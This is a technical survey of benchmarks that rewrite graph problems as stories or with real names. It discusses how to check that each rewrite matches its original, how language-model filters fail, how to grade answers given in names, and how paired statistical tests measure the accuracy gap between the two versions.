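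A program cuts a small problem out of a large network by starting at a random node and repeatedly moving to a random neighbour, occasionally jumping back to the start. It keeps the nodes it visited most often, which tend to be close together and well connected. Molecules are small enough to use whole. Templates turn each network or molecule into text, and exact algorithms compute the answers. The largest problems have 20 to 50 nodes, depending on the task.

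The edges come from a database and can be wrong. One example asks for the largest group of researchers who have all worked with one another, and the list includes both "Manfred Schmidt-Schauss" and "Manfred Schmidt-Schauß". These are almost certainly two spellings of one name, but the database treats them as two co-authors, so the largest group has three members instead of two. A model that counts them as one person and answers accordingly will get no credit.

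Missing edges are even less reliable. Tang and colleagues link two researchers only if they collaborated at least five times between 2003 and 2018, so a pair with four joint papers has no edge, just like a pair who never worked together. In the airport problems, they add an edge between every two airports. If there is no direct flight, the edge's weight is the shortest distance through other airports, so the distance is correct but the edge doesn't represent an actual flight.

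GraphArena has no numbered version of its problems, which is the main difficulty in using it to measure a gap. Tang and colleagues did test GPT-4o on both real graphs and random ones of similar size. On small graphs, the model found the common neighbours of two nodes in 98.6% of random graphs and 77.8% of real ones. They take this as a sign that random graphs are too easy. That may be right, but the real problems differ from the random ones in both structure and content, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two.

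The missing version would not be hard to make, because a program can reverse the slot filling by replacing every name with a number. The encyclopedia problems would need a little more care. Each edge in them also has a label, such as "country" or "genre", which the program would have to drop or replace with something neutral.

### True, false and invented content

A realistic item can contain true statements about the world, false ones, or statements about things that don't exist. This choice affects the score independently of how well the text preserves the graph.

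When a realistic problem uses true facts, a model can sometimes answer it from memory. One GraphArena problem asks for the shortest path between Texas and the United States in a small graph of encyclopedia entries. The two are directly linked, so a model that has learned that Texas is in the United States can answer without using the list of links. If the entries had numbers instead of names, the model would have to find the link in the list. Recalled facts can therefore raise the score on the realistic version and understate the gap between the two versions. They can also lower the score, as when a model recalls a joint paper by two researchers who are not linked in the graph because they fall below the five-collaboration limit.

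When real names are put on a random graph, as can happen when GPT-4o names the nodes, the problem contains false statements about the world. The tested model's knowledge then works against it, and a drop in accuracy could mean that it relied on that knowledge instead of the text. This is different from failing to find the shortest route because the word "node" is missing.

Invented places avoid both problems. No model has learned how far it is from Xundral View to Trelvon Bay, so it can only use the distances in the text. Yuan and colleagues describe semantic names as a possible distraction because of what the reader associates with them, but a made-up name has few associations beyond sounding like a place. A model that solves a problem with invented names might therefore still fail when the names are real, such as Marseille. Labels like "student 1" work in much the same way, since nobody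 can check whether student 1 and student 3 are friends.

Some content is partly real and partly invented. GraphArena's social networks use the friendships of an actual community, but the names, such as Michelle Nelson and Kevin Brooks, are pseudonyms, so a model has nothing to recall about these people. A story can also make a false statement harmless, as the parcel charges do in the four-city example.

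The cleanest way to measure the effect of world knowledge would be to describe one random graph twice, using the same story, once with invented places and once with real cities. Any systematic difference in accuracy would then come from the names, most plausibly from what the model knows about the real cities.

### What each method costs

| | Slot filling (GRIT) | Hand-written stories (EHOP) | Real networks (GraphArena) |
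|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Exact if the template is right | Exact if the template is right; inversion needs a proof | Exact copy of a database that may contain errors |
| Naturalness | Everyday settings, random structure | Plausible motives, numbered people | Real structure, bare lists of links |
| Variety | 31 stories, four naming schemes | Nine stories, one naming scheme | Five sources, millions of names |
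| Main cost | Writing templates and lists of names | Writing stories and matching the rules | Obtaining and cleaning the data |

None of the three reads much like a question from an ordinary user. Duchnowski and colleagues call their stories "quite transparent" and point out that few people could give a number for their satisfaction with every museum in Paris. The inverted stories are even stranger. In one, the party host now wants the evenings to be as awkward as possible and invites two people together only if they used to be a couple. GraphArena's text reads like a database export, although it names real people.

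The biggest disadvantage of templates is that they offer less variety than a language model, which can write a new story for every item. A model can also memorize a small set of templates during training. For this reason, Yuan and colleagues kept 24 stories out of their training data. They fine-tuned a model with access to graph tools on the other stories, and it scored about 16 points lower on a test set with new stories and new names. Once a template benchmark is public, its stories can become as familiar to models as textbook wording, and its designers have to write new ones.

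Writing templates is less work than it sounds. EHOP used nine stories, each with a standard and an inverted wording, to turn 850 problems into 6,800 items. Adding another thousand problems would take computing time for the solver but no more writing. If a language model did the rephrasing instead, it would have to rewrite every new item, and someone would have to check each one.

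## Checking that the rephrased item matches the original

Benchmark builders need to compare each rephrased item with its original before including it. For graph problems, an ordinary program can do nearly all of this without mistakes if the builders have kept the renaming map and defined exactly what counts as a match. Several projects have instead asked a language model whether a rewrite is sound. This is easier to set up, but it lets some faulty items through and rejects some good ones.

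### What counts as a match

Two versions of an item are in exact correspondence when every node, edge, direction, weight, rule and answer of the original appears once in the rephrased item, and nothing else does. For the four-city problem, this comes down to four conditions:

1. The renaming map is one-to-one. Each node has one city, and no two nodes share a city.
2. The edges are the same once we turn the cities back into numbers, including their weights and, in a directed graph, their directions.
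3. The question sets the same task between the same two endpoints, with the same rule for ties.
4. The stored answer is the original answer with the same map applied to it.

If E is the set of edges in the original and E′ the set in the new version, the second condition is

(u, v, w) ∈ E if and only if (ρ(u), ρ(v), w) ∈ E′

where u and v are the ends of an edge, w is its weight and ρ is the renaming map. Read from left to right, the condition rules out lost edges. Read from right to left, it rules out invented ones. If a story rescales the weights, the w on the right has to change by the same factor, and so does any length in the answer.

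The check needs to compare the lists of nodes as well as the edges, because comparing edges alone can't show whether a node with no edges is missing. For example, a city with no roads appears only in the list of cities, and losing it would change the answer to "How many separate groups of cities are there?"

The third condition is harder to check with a program because it depends on wording. For example, a story that asks for the cheapest route "with as few stops as possible" adds a tie-breaking rule. If two routes tie for cheapest but one has more stops, that route is correct in the original and wrong in the story, even though the story preserves every edge.

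### Comparing two lists of edges

The program takes the stored graph, the renaming map and the new text, and works as follows:

1. Check that the map contains as many different new names as there are nodes.
2. Go through the new text and take two names and a weight from every sentence that describes an edge.
3. Use the map in reverse to turn each name back into a number. Reject the item if a name is not in the map.
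4. If the graph is undirected, put the lower number first, so that "Tokyo–Paris" and "Paris–Tokyo" count as the same edge.
5. Reject the item if either list contains an edge that the other lacks, or if the new text gives an edge twice.
6. Compare the list of nodes and the endpoints in the question in the same way.
7. Run the solver on the recovered graph and compare the result with the stored answer.

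Suppose a model's rewrite of the four-city problem contains the edges Paris–Lyon 4, Tokyo–Paris 2, Lyon–Tokyo 1, Lyon–Marseille 8 and Tokyo–Marseille 5. Steps 3 and 4 turn them into (0, 1, 4), (0, 2, 2), (1, 2, 1), (1, 3, 8) and (2, 3, 5). The first three match the original, but the last two should be (1, 3, 5) and (2, 3, 8), so the model swapped two weights. The numbers of nodes and edges are still correct, but the shortest route is now 7 instead of 8.

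The comparison itself takes a fraction of a second, even for a graph with hundreds of edges. The program looks up two names per edge, so the work grows in proportion to the number of edges.

Extracting the edges from the text is the difficult step. If a template produced the text, every sentence has a known form, but a language model may phrase each edge differently. A program that skips sentences that don't match its patterns can then miss an invented edge. For example, a program that searches for "Sending a parcel between ___ and ___ costs ___ euros" would miss "There is also an express van from Paris to Marseille for 6 euros". The program should flag any unmatched sentence that mentions a node or a number for a person to read.

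The easiest way to avoid this is to have the language model write only the story and a program insert the edges. *Less is More* (2025) uses an even simpler format. Each item gives a key matching numbers to words, such as 0 for "Phasmatida" and 2 for "eulogy", and then lists the edges by number. Some questions use the words, such as how many nodes "eulogy" can reach in one step. Renaming the nodes leaves the edge list unchanged, so it can't introduce errors there. The drawback for a rephrasing test is that the model being tested can solve the problem using the numbers and translate only at the start and end.

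If the edges have to be in free prose, a second language model can extract them as a list for the program to compare. This is safer than asking that model whether the two versions match, because a mistake in extraction will usually make a good item fail the comparison. A bad item can pass only if the mistake happens to undo the error in the rewrite. The extracting model should not see the original, because it may use it to fill in an edge missing from the rewrite.

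The model also has to read graphs well. Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on a benchmark with graphs of up to 10,000 nodes. Llama extracted the complete graph from the prompt in only 55.1% of cases. As a checker, such a model would reject a large share of the good items, though a much stronger model working with graphs of 20 nodes would have an easier job.

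### When nobody kept the map

Without the renaming map, the program has to search for one that makes the two edge lists agree. This is the graph isomorphism problem. Two graphs are isomorphic if their nodes can be matched one-to-one so that two nodes share an edge in the first graph exactly when their matches share an edge in the second.

There are 24 possible maps for four nodes, about 3.6 million for ten, and about 8 × 10⁴⁷ for 40. Programs for this problem first narrow the choice with features such as the number of edges at each node, so they don't have to try every map. They are usually fast on graphs of the size found in benchmarks.

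The more serious problem is that the search may find the wrong map. Suppose a rewrite swaps Lyon and Tokyo in all the edges but keeps the stored route Paris, Tokyo, Lyon, Marseille. The new graph is isomorphic to the original, and its shortest route still has length 8, but that route is now Paris, Lyon, Tokyo, Marseille. The stored route has length 4 + 1 + 8 = 13. An isomorphism test alone would accept the item, but the seven-step comparison would reject it because the edges don't match under the map that produced the answer.

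Some graphs also allow more than one map. In the four-city problem, only one map fits because all five weights are different. Without the weights, four maps fit, because Paris and Marseille can be swapped, and so can Lyon and Tokyo. The edges then don't show which city stands for node 0. Storing the map when the item is made avoids the search.

### Why matching answers is not enough

It is tempting to skip the edges, solve both versions and compare the results. The four-city problem shows what this misses. Its correct answer is 8, and a rewrite can lose any one of five edges:

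| Missing edge | Routes that remain | Shortest |
|---|---|---|
| Paris–Lyon (0–1) | 8 and 10 | 8 |
| Paris–Tokyo (0–2) | 9 and 13 | 9 |
| Lyon–Tokyo (1–2) | 9 and 10 | 9 |
| Lyon–Marseille (1–3) | 10 and 13 | 10 |
| Tokyo–Marseille (2–3) | 8 and 9 | 8 |

Comparing answers would catch the loss of Lyon–Tokyo but not Tokyo–Marseille. Removing an edge can change the length of the shortest route only if the edge lies on that route. If a graph has 110 edges and its only shortest route uses four of them, a rewrite can lose any one of the other 106 without changing the answer.

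A rephrased item with the right answer but the wrong graph may still distort the comparison with the original. Omitting the Paris–Lyon edge also removes the tempting route through Lyon alone, which has length 9. A model that stops at the first plausible two-edge route would get the original wrong but can't choose that route in the rephrased version. This makes the rephrased item easier, which could hide a real gap in performance between the two versions.

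For yes-or-no tasks, an unchanged answer is even weaker evidence that the rewrite matches the original. In one of GraphPile's published examples, the task is to decide whether a graph with 13 edges contains a cycle. The edges connect nine nodes, and a nine-node graph without a cycle can have at most eight edges, so a rewrite would have to lose at least five edges before the correct answer changed. The item also gives too narrow a range of node numbers, as does GraphPile's shortest-path example, so it makes sense to check the originals' node lists against their edges before renaming anything.

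### GraphPile's True-or-False filter

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o check its own renaming. For each item, they gave it the original problem and solution along with the rephrased problem and solution, and asked whether the nodes and edges corresponded one-to-one. GPT-4o was told to return only "True" or "False", without an explanation, and they discarded the pairs it marked "False".

The instruction covers the most important condition, but it doesn't mention weights, directions, endpoints or the wording of the task. A careful reader would probably treat a changed weight as a changed edge, but the instruction could say so explicitly. The one-word answer is a bigger weakness. On a graph with 110 edges, GPT-4o has to make more than a hundred comparisons without writing any of them down, and an answer of "False" doesn't show what to repair. If GPT-4o listed the edges it found in each version,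 the output would be longer, but a program could compare the lists and report exactly which edge was missing.

The paper doesn't report how many items the filter rejected or how often it was wrong. GraphPile contains 848,965 numbered problems with worked solutions and 743,465 renamed ones. If GPT-4o renamed every numbered problem exactly once, the filter must have removed about 12% of them, but the paper doesn't specify whether it did. Even the exact rejection rate wouldn't show how many of the rejected items were good or how many faulty ones passed.

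Comparing edges and answers would miss the mistake in the published example where a count became "Bob Smith". The example comes from a different part of GraphPile, the execution traces, in which a solution records the steps of a running program. This program pairs up nodes from two groups. In the original, node 0 is alone on the left and nodes 1, 2 and 3 are on the right, so the program's setting for the number of nodes on the left is n_left = 1.

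The renamed version calls the nodes Alice Johnson, Bob Smith, Catherine Lee and David Brown. The problem text correctly keeps n_left = 1, but the worked solution mistakenly changes it to n_left = Bob Smith, because node 1 was renamed Bob Smith. All three edges are intact, and the final pair, Alice Johnson and Bob Smith, is the correct renaming of (0, 1).

This item has a second fault. The program still contains a loop that starts from node 0, but the renamed graph has no node 0, so running the printed code on the renamed data would find no pairs. Since the instructions are to trace through the code, the stored answer is wrong for the question as printed.

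Zhang and colleagues describe the True-or-False filter only for their real-world graph data and don't say they applied it to the traces, so this example doesn't show that the filter failed. It is a good reason to check not just the edges but anything else that depends on the old node numbers, such as program code or an instruction to visit lower-numbered nodes first.

### Can language models recognise a renamed graph?

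In *Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure*, Thushalika, Kishanthan and Hevapathige (2026) tested a similar judgement by asking three models whether the graphs in each pair were isomorphic. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, all well behind the best models of late 2026.

The first experiment had 400 pairs of different graphs with 8 to 15 nodes. The two graphs differed in the number of nodes in 100 pairs, in the number of edges in another 100, and in both in another 100. The last 100 pairs were harder to tell apart because the two graphs had the same number of nodes and edges, and corresponding nodes had the same number of edges. Only the pattern of the edges differed, for example with triangles in one graph and four-node loops in the other.

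For the second experiment, Thushalika and colleagues generated 400 random connected graphs, 100 each with 5, 10, 15 and 20 nodes. They paired each graph with a copy whose node numbers they had shuffled, so every pair is isomorphic.

They wrote the graphs in three formats: a list of edges, two parallel lists of edge endpoints, and a matrix. They also used two prompts, a short one with only the question and a longer one that defined isomorphism, explained that node names are arbitrary, suggested properties to compare, and required a one-label answer. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the three formats. Specificity is the accuracy on different graphs, and sensitivity is the accuracy on renumbered copies.

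| Model | Prompt | Different graphs | Renumbered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Short | 100% | 0–0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Long | 91.5–99.8% | 11.2–18.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Short | 100% | 0–0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Long | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Short | 97.5–99.5% | 2.0–11.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Long | 98.2–100% | 4.5–39.2% |

The high scores in the first column are misleading on their own. A program that always answered "not isomorphic" would score 100% on the different graphs and 0% on the copies, and Gemini did almost that. The two scores average between 49.8% and 68.7%, and a constant answer would average 50%. The format also mattered. With the long prompt, Llama recognised 39.2% of the copies when given two parallel lists and 4.5% when given matrices.

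A model with these error rates would reject most or all of the good rewrites if used as a filter. GraphPile's filter let through more than 740,000 items, so GPT-4o evidently didn't answer "False" to nearly everything there. Differences between the two tasks probably explain the different results.

In the isomorphism test, the models had to find the map between the two graphs themselves. Checking renamed items is easier because the edges are often still in the original order, so the model can match the names line by line. If the prompt includes the map, no search is needed. Thushalika and colleagues also didn't test any prompt that asked for reasoning, and it is hard to match two 20-node graphs without writing anything down.

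Thushalika and colleagues didn't include pairs of identical graphs with identical numbering either. If a model called even those pairs "not isomorphic", its low score on the renumbered copies would reflect a habit of giving that answer. If it recognised them as isomorphic, the renumbering would explain the low score. The researchers acknowledge that their experiment can't separate these explanations.

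The high scores on pairs of different graphs are only weak evidence that a model would work well as a filter. A filter typically has to detect that one edge out of 110 is missing or that two weights have been swapped. The test had no weights and wasn't designed to make the different graphs near-copies of each other, so a model could reject all of those pairs and still miss a single lost edge.

### Filters that judge clarity and realism

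A rephrased item can match the original exactly, but its story may be confusing or absurd, and a model might then fail for reasons that have little to do with memorisation. GraphGym, the benchmark by Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues, has a filter for such items. Its tasks come in an explicit version, which states the graph problem directly, and an implicit version, which presents it as a real-life story. A language model wrote both versions, and programs insert the graphs.

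A language model then acts as a judge and scores each task from 1 to 5 on four points:

- **Clarity:** whether the reader can tell what to do without guessing.
- **Graph suitability:** whether the graph fits the task. A graph with hardly any branches would be a poor choice for a route-finding problem.
- **Naturalness:** whether the story resembles a plausible practical problem.
- **Answer uniqueness:** whether there is one correct answer, or a rule that settles ties.

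The framework drops any task that scores below 3 on any point. Of the 265 tasks that reached this stage, 202 passed, so the filter removed 24%. The judging cost 13 cents in total.

Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues checked the judge by having two people with knowledge of graph algorithms score 20 randomly chosen tasks on the same scale. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.89 between the judge and one person, 0.88 between the judge and the other, and 0.90 between the two people. Agreement was weakest on naturalness, where kappa between the two people was only 0.58. Twenty tasks are too few to estimate how often a bad task passes, because only a few of them are likely to score below 3.

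None of the four scores measures whether the explicit and implicit versions describe the same problem. A story with a missing edge can still be clear and natural and have a unique answer. A rubric like this is useful after comparing the edges, but it can't replace that comparison. The stored answers need a separate check. In GraphGym, people ran test cases and found errors in about 20% of the solver programs that the language model wrote.

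*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) combines a rubric with automated checks. In its benchmark, models write code to solve algorithm problems that another model has rewritten to remove their textbook phrasing. A reference solver must reproduce the stated output of every example in the rewritten text. Other checks confirm that the input limits are unchanged and that the text doesn't name the algorithm. A second model then scores the rewrite for ambiguity, completeness, faithfulness and naturalness. It comes from a different company than the rewriting model because models may favour their own work. That risk applies to GraphPile, which uses GPT-4o to judge GPT-4o's own output.

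A rewrite has to pass every program check and reach a minimum on every score, so good style can't make up for a wrong answer. A more questionable requirement is that a model not otherwise involved in the process has to solve each rewrite, to prove that it is solvable. This also discards sound rewrites whose wording misleads that model, which are the items most likely to reveal brittleness.

After all these checks, three students compared 480 of the accepted rewrites with their originals. By majority vote, they found that 20 (4.2%) changed the task or introduced an error. Sayeedi and colleagues removed those 20, but if the same rate holds for the rest of the benchmark's 2,114 statements, roughly 70 faulty ones remain. These rewrites are more ambitious than renaming, since some deliberately make an easy problem look hard, so 4.2% is not an estimate of the error rate for renamed graphs. Still,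 the result shows that running a solver on a few examples doesn't guarantee that the text is faithful to the original.

For mathematical word problems, the nearest equivalent of an edge list is the list of quantities. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) describes two checks for rewritten questions. A program first confirms that the answer and every quantity the question depends on are still there. Opoku and Banahene then read the text for missing information, extra or missing steps of reasoning, and unnatural phrasing. The second check is necessary because a rewrite can keep every number and still change the meaning, for example by turning "three more than Ann" into "three times as many as Ann".

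### What gets past an imperfect filter

The effect of a filter depends on how many items are defective to begin with. Suppose 10 out of 100 rephrased items are defective, and the filter catches 80% of these and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. On average, it removes 8 defective items and 4.5 good ones, leaving 2 defective items and 85.5 good ones. The defective share falls from 10% to about 2.3% (2 / 87.5).

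In general, if d is the share of defective items before filtering, c the share of those that the filter catches, and r the share of good items that it wrongly rejects, the defective share of the survivors is

d(1 − c) / [d(1 − c) + (1 − d)(1 − r)]

With the same filter, if 20% of items are defective at the start, 5% of those that pass will be defective, and if 50% are defective at the start, about 17% will be. Language models damage far more items with large graphs than with small ones, so a filter that works well on small graphs can leave many errors among large ones, even if it is equally accurate on both.

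*RARE* (2026), a benchmark for searching financial, legal and patent documents, measured error rates for two language-model filters. Eight researchers checked the filters' verdicts on 480 items, 120 passed and 120 rejected by each filter.

| Filter | Defective among 120 passed | Sound among 120 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 8 | 51 |
| Question logic | 12 | 59 |

The paper reports a missed-defect rate of 4.2% (20 of 480 items), but half of those items had already failed the filters. A benchmark's users see only the items that passed, and 20 of those 240 (8.3%) were defective. Nearly half of the rejected items were sound, a loss the paper accepts on the grounds that it is better to exclude some valid items than to keep flawed ones. The items were questions about documents, so the figures don't carry over to graphs, but they show how often a plausible filter can pass defective items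 and reject sound ones.

The defects that remain after filtering can still create a false gap, though a smaller one than before. If every defect changes the correct answer, a model that makes no mistakes loses 2.3 points from the 2.3% of remaining items that are defective. A model that solves 70% of the originals loses about 1.6 points if the defects are equally common among the items it can solve. An error of this size would hardly matter in a study that reports a 20-point gap, but it could account for most of a gap of two or three points. Defects that make an item easier reduce the measured gap, so the error doesn't always exaggerate it.

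Wrongful rejections cause a different problem, because they are unlikely to be spread evenly. The more edges an item has, the more chances a filter has to flag an error that isn't there. If the chance of a false alarm is 0.3% per edge, the filter will reject about 3% of the good items with 10 edges (1 − 0.997¹⁰) and about 28% of those with 110 edges. A test that started with 50 good items of each size would end up with about 48 small graphs and 36 large ones.

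Rejecting more large graphs than small ones skews the average gap if renaming does more harm on large graphs. If the true gap is 2 points on the small graphs and 12 on the large ones, it averages 7 points in the original mix but only about 6.3 among the items that are kept. Removing the numbered partner of each rejected item keeps the comparison fair for the remaining items, but it doesn't restore the original share of large graphs. Reporting the gap separately for each size solves the problem, as does weighting each size by its share of the original test.

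It is better still to replace rejected items than to drop them. A program that compares the edges can identify the wrong ones and request a new rewrite of the same graph until one passes. If half of the rewrites of large graphs fail, each large graph will need two attempts on average, but the benchmark will keep its planned mix of sizes.

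## Scoring and comparing the two versions

The model now answers every item that passed the filter, as well as the original problem behind each one. It answers the original in node numbers and the rephrased item in names, so the grading program has to be equally strict with both. If the program is stricter about names, the scores will differ even when the model reasons equally well in both versions.

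### Grading an answer in new names

The simplest way to score the rewritten version is to translate the model's answer back with the renaming map, so that "Paris, Tokyo, Lyon, Marseille" becomes 0, 2, 1, 3, and compare the result with the stored answer.

Names are easier to get slightly wrong than numbers. A model may write "Cordoba" for "Córdoba" or "the Tokyo depot" for "Tokyo". Marking such answers wrong would lower only the rephrased score. The program should ignore capitals and accents, and a person should check any name it can't find in the map.

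Comparing with a stored answer fails when an item has several correct answers. One of the items that Zhang and colleagues published from GraphPile asks for the diameter of a small graph of encyclopedia entries, which is the largest distance between any two nodes, counted in edges along the shortest route. The model also has to give a path of that length. The graph has eight nodes and nine edges:

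| Node | Linked to |
|---|---|
| Time in Chile | Isla de Maipo, Los Andes |
| Los Andes | Time in Chile, Peugeot 505, Renault 12, Renault 18 |
| Renault 12 | Los Andes, Renault 18, Canada, Santa Isabel Córdoba |
| Renault 18 | Los Andes, Renault 12, Santa Isabel Córdoba |

The diameter is 4, and three paths from Isla de Maipo attain it:

- Isla de Maipo, Time in Chile, Los Andes, Renault 12, Canada
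- Isla de Maipo, Time in Chile, Los Andes, Renault 12, Santa Isabel Córdoba
- Isla de Maipo, Time in Chile, Los Andes, Renault 18, Santa Isabel Córdoba

GraphPile stores only one answer, a list that runs from Canada to Isla de Maipo. Six lists are correct, partly because the item doesn't say which end to start from, so a grader that accepts only the stored list marks the other five wrong.

This kind of grading also distorts the comparison between versions. Suppose a model always finds a correct path but picks one of the three at random, and the grader ignores direction. The model will score about 33% on both versions, and on average 44% of the items (2 × 1/3 × 2/3) will seem to change from right to wrong or back. If the names influence which path the model picks, its scores on the two versions will also differ, although every answer is correct.

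It is safer to test whether the answer satisfies the problem. For the diameter item, the program checks that each node in the list has an edge to the next, that the path has four edges, and that no shorter route joins its two ends. The last check is easy to forget, but without it the program would accept the path Peugeot 505, Los Andes, Renault 18, Santa Isabel Córdoba, Renault 12, which has four edges even though its ends are only two edges apart. For a shortest-path item, the program checks the endpoints and the edges, then compares the total weight with the solver's. The same code can grade both versions if it translates the names first.

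Another option is to ask only questions with a unique answer. In GRIT, Yuan and colleagues require a strict match with the stored answer. This is safe for the length of a route or the smallest number of colours, since ties between solutions don't change either value.

### What the gap leaves out

The gap is the model's accuracy on the original items minus its accuracy on the rephrased versions, so it is positive when the model does better on the originals. Yuan and colleagues report the gap's absolute value in one of their comparisons, but it is better to keep the sign. The absolute value doesn't show whether the model did better or worse on the rephrased versions. It also tends to be above zero even when the wording has no effect, because chance differences in either direction count as positive.

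Even with its sign, the gap is only a net figure. If b is the number of items that the model solves only in the original version, c the number that it solves only in the rephrased version, and n the number of pairs, then

gap = (b − c) / n

A gap of zero can mean that no item changed, or that 30 items changed in each direction. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers about breast scans before and after small changes to the question. For one model, gains and losses nearly cancelled out and accuracy rose by only 1.8 points, but the imbalance between them was still statistically significant. Publishing b and c along with the gap takes no extra work and shows how many items changed.

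When each item has several rephrased versions, another useful measure is the share of items that the model solves in every version. This share falls as the number of versions grows, even if the rewording has no effect on the model. A model with a 90% chance of solving an item on any attempt will solve it four times out of four only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The share therefore means little without a comparison to the share of items that the model solves in all of four attempts at the original.

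The second is the variance of accuracy across naming schemes. Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, on abstractly worded shortest-path problems under GRIT's four schemes. It scored 83.33%, 66.67%, 75.00% and 70.00%, which gives a variance of 0.00525, or a standard deviation of 7.2 points. These percentages fit 60 questions per scheme. With so few, random variation between attempts could by itself produce a variance of up to 0.0032 (0.7375 × 0.2625 / 60), about 60% of the measured figure, so the variance alone can't show how much of the spread comes from the names.

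### A worked comparison

Suppose a model answers 200 items in both versions, once each:

| | Rephrased solved | Rephrased not solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original solved | 150 | 20 | 170 |
| Original not solved | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Total | 158 | 42 | 200 |

Accuracy falls from 85% to 79%, a gap of six points. To judge whether chance could explain it, the usual tool is McNemar's test, which uses only the 28 items that the model solved in one version and not the other. The 172 items with the same result in both versions carry no information about direction. If rephrasing makes no difference, each of the 28 is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8, in either direction, is

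p = 2 × [C(28, 0) + C(28, 1) + … + C(28, 8)] / 2²⁸ ≈ 0.036

where C(28, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of 28. By the conventional threshold of 0.05, the gap is statistically significant.

A researcher who has only the two percentages has to treat them as results from two unrelated sets of 200 items. The standard error of the difference (how much it typically varies by chance) is then √(0.82 × 0.18 × 2 / 200), or 3.8 points, where 0.82 is the average accuracy. A gap of six points is 1.56 standard errors, which gives p ≈ 0.12, so the same data now look inconclusive.

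The results differ because an unpaired test has to allow for the possibility that one set happened to contain easier items. Here both sets contain the same problems, so that can't have happened. An item with a large, dense graph is hard under any names, and subtracting one result from the other removes this shared difficulty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for one model on two versions:

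Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

A and B are an item's scores on its two versions, each 1 or 0, and the covariance measures how strongly success on one version is associated with success on the other. In the example, the variance of A − B is 0.1275 + 0.1659 − 2 × 0.0785 = 0.1364, less than half the 0.2934 used in an unpaired comparison. The standard error of the gap falls to 2.6 points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 11.1 points. If success on the two versions were unrelated, about 59 items would have scored differently on the two versions, instead of 28.

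The same six-point gap can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many items changed:

| Solved only in the original | Solved only in the rephrased version | p |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.036 |
| 36 | 24 | 0.155 |

Benchmark developers should publish the result for each item, because a paired test requires them. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which presents a software library for running these tests, reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Only the total scores were public, so the analysis had to use an unpaired test, and three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. A paired test might have found some of these gaps significant.

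A p-value of 0.036 is also fragile. If three of the 20 losses came from defective items that the filter missed, removing those pairs would raise it to 0.11.

### How many items a test needs

With 200 items and the same rate of changes, a true gap of six points would reach significance only about 62% of the time. To raise that to the usual 80%, a researcher would need about 300 items in a paired test, or about 640 per version in an unpaired one. Detecting a true gap of three points equally often would take about 1,200 pairs.

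Very small tests can detect only very large gaps. In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), two methods attempt 20 problems. The first solves eight that the second fails, and the second solves one that the first fails. The difference is 35 points, but the exact test gives p ≈ 0.039, slightly weaker evidence than a six-point difference on 200 items. *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues that the usual normal-curve formulas tend to make error bars much too narrow on small benchmarks, so the exact test is a good choice at this size.

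The uncertainty in a score also depends on what the researcher wants to generalise to. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), the US standards agency NIST distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The estimate for the wider population is more uncertain, because a different sample of questions would give a different score. This population is hypothetical for most benchmarks, but when graphs are randomly generated, the generator defines it, so a researcher who doubts a result can draw another 200 graphs and repeat the test.

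### Running the same item again

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can solve an item once and fail it the next time. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes a retest in which models had to reject flawed problems. Anthropic's Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed problems of one type the first time and 8 the second time, but it gave the same verdict both times on only 11 of the 18. On sound versions of these problems, its verdicts did not change.

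A rephrasing study should therefore run the original items at least twice. Suppose a second run of the originals in the worked example produces 13 losses and 11 gains. Most of the 28 changes after rephrasing would be ordinary variation, and the evidence for an effect would be the imbalance of 20 to 8. McNemar's test already accounts for ordinary variation, because random changes are equally likely in both directions.

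The test doesn't work if the researcher rephrases only the items that the model solved the first time. The score on those items can't rise, so random variation in the model's answers will look like a drop caused by rephrasing. In the example, the model fails 20 of the 170 solved items after rephrasing, an apparent loss of 11.8%. But it would also fail 13 of the 170, or 7.6%, if the researcher reran them with the original wording.

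Averaging several attempts at each version takes more computing, but it makes the comparison more sensitive without requiring new problems. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) distinguishes noise caused by variation in a model's answers to the same question from noise caused by the choice of questions, and finds that the first is usually larger in paired comparisons. For HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems, he estimates that the smallest significant difference between two typical models is 11 points in an unpaired test, 8 in a paired test, and 2 to 4 in a paired test with averaging.

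Miller advises against trying to remove the randomness by setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most probable next word every time. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions in a single word, and its chances of being right are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always answers correctly if its chance was above one half and always incorrectly if it was below, which triples the variance between questions. In a rephrasing test, new names that lower the chance of success from 51% to 49% would then turn a success into a failure, so the model would look far more brittle than it is. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, also warns that outputs still vary at temperature zero because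 of how providers process requests in batches. It recommends several trials per item and error bars on every result.

### Rewording without a story

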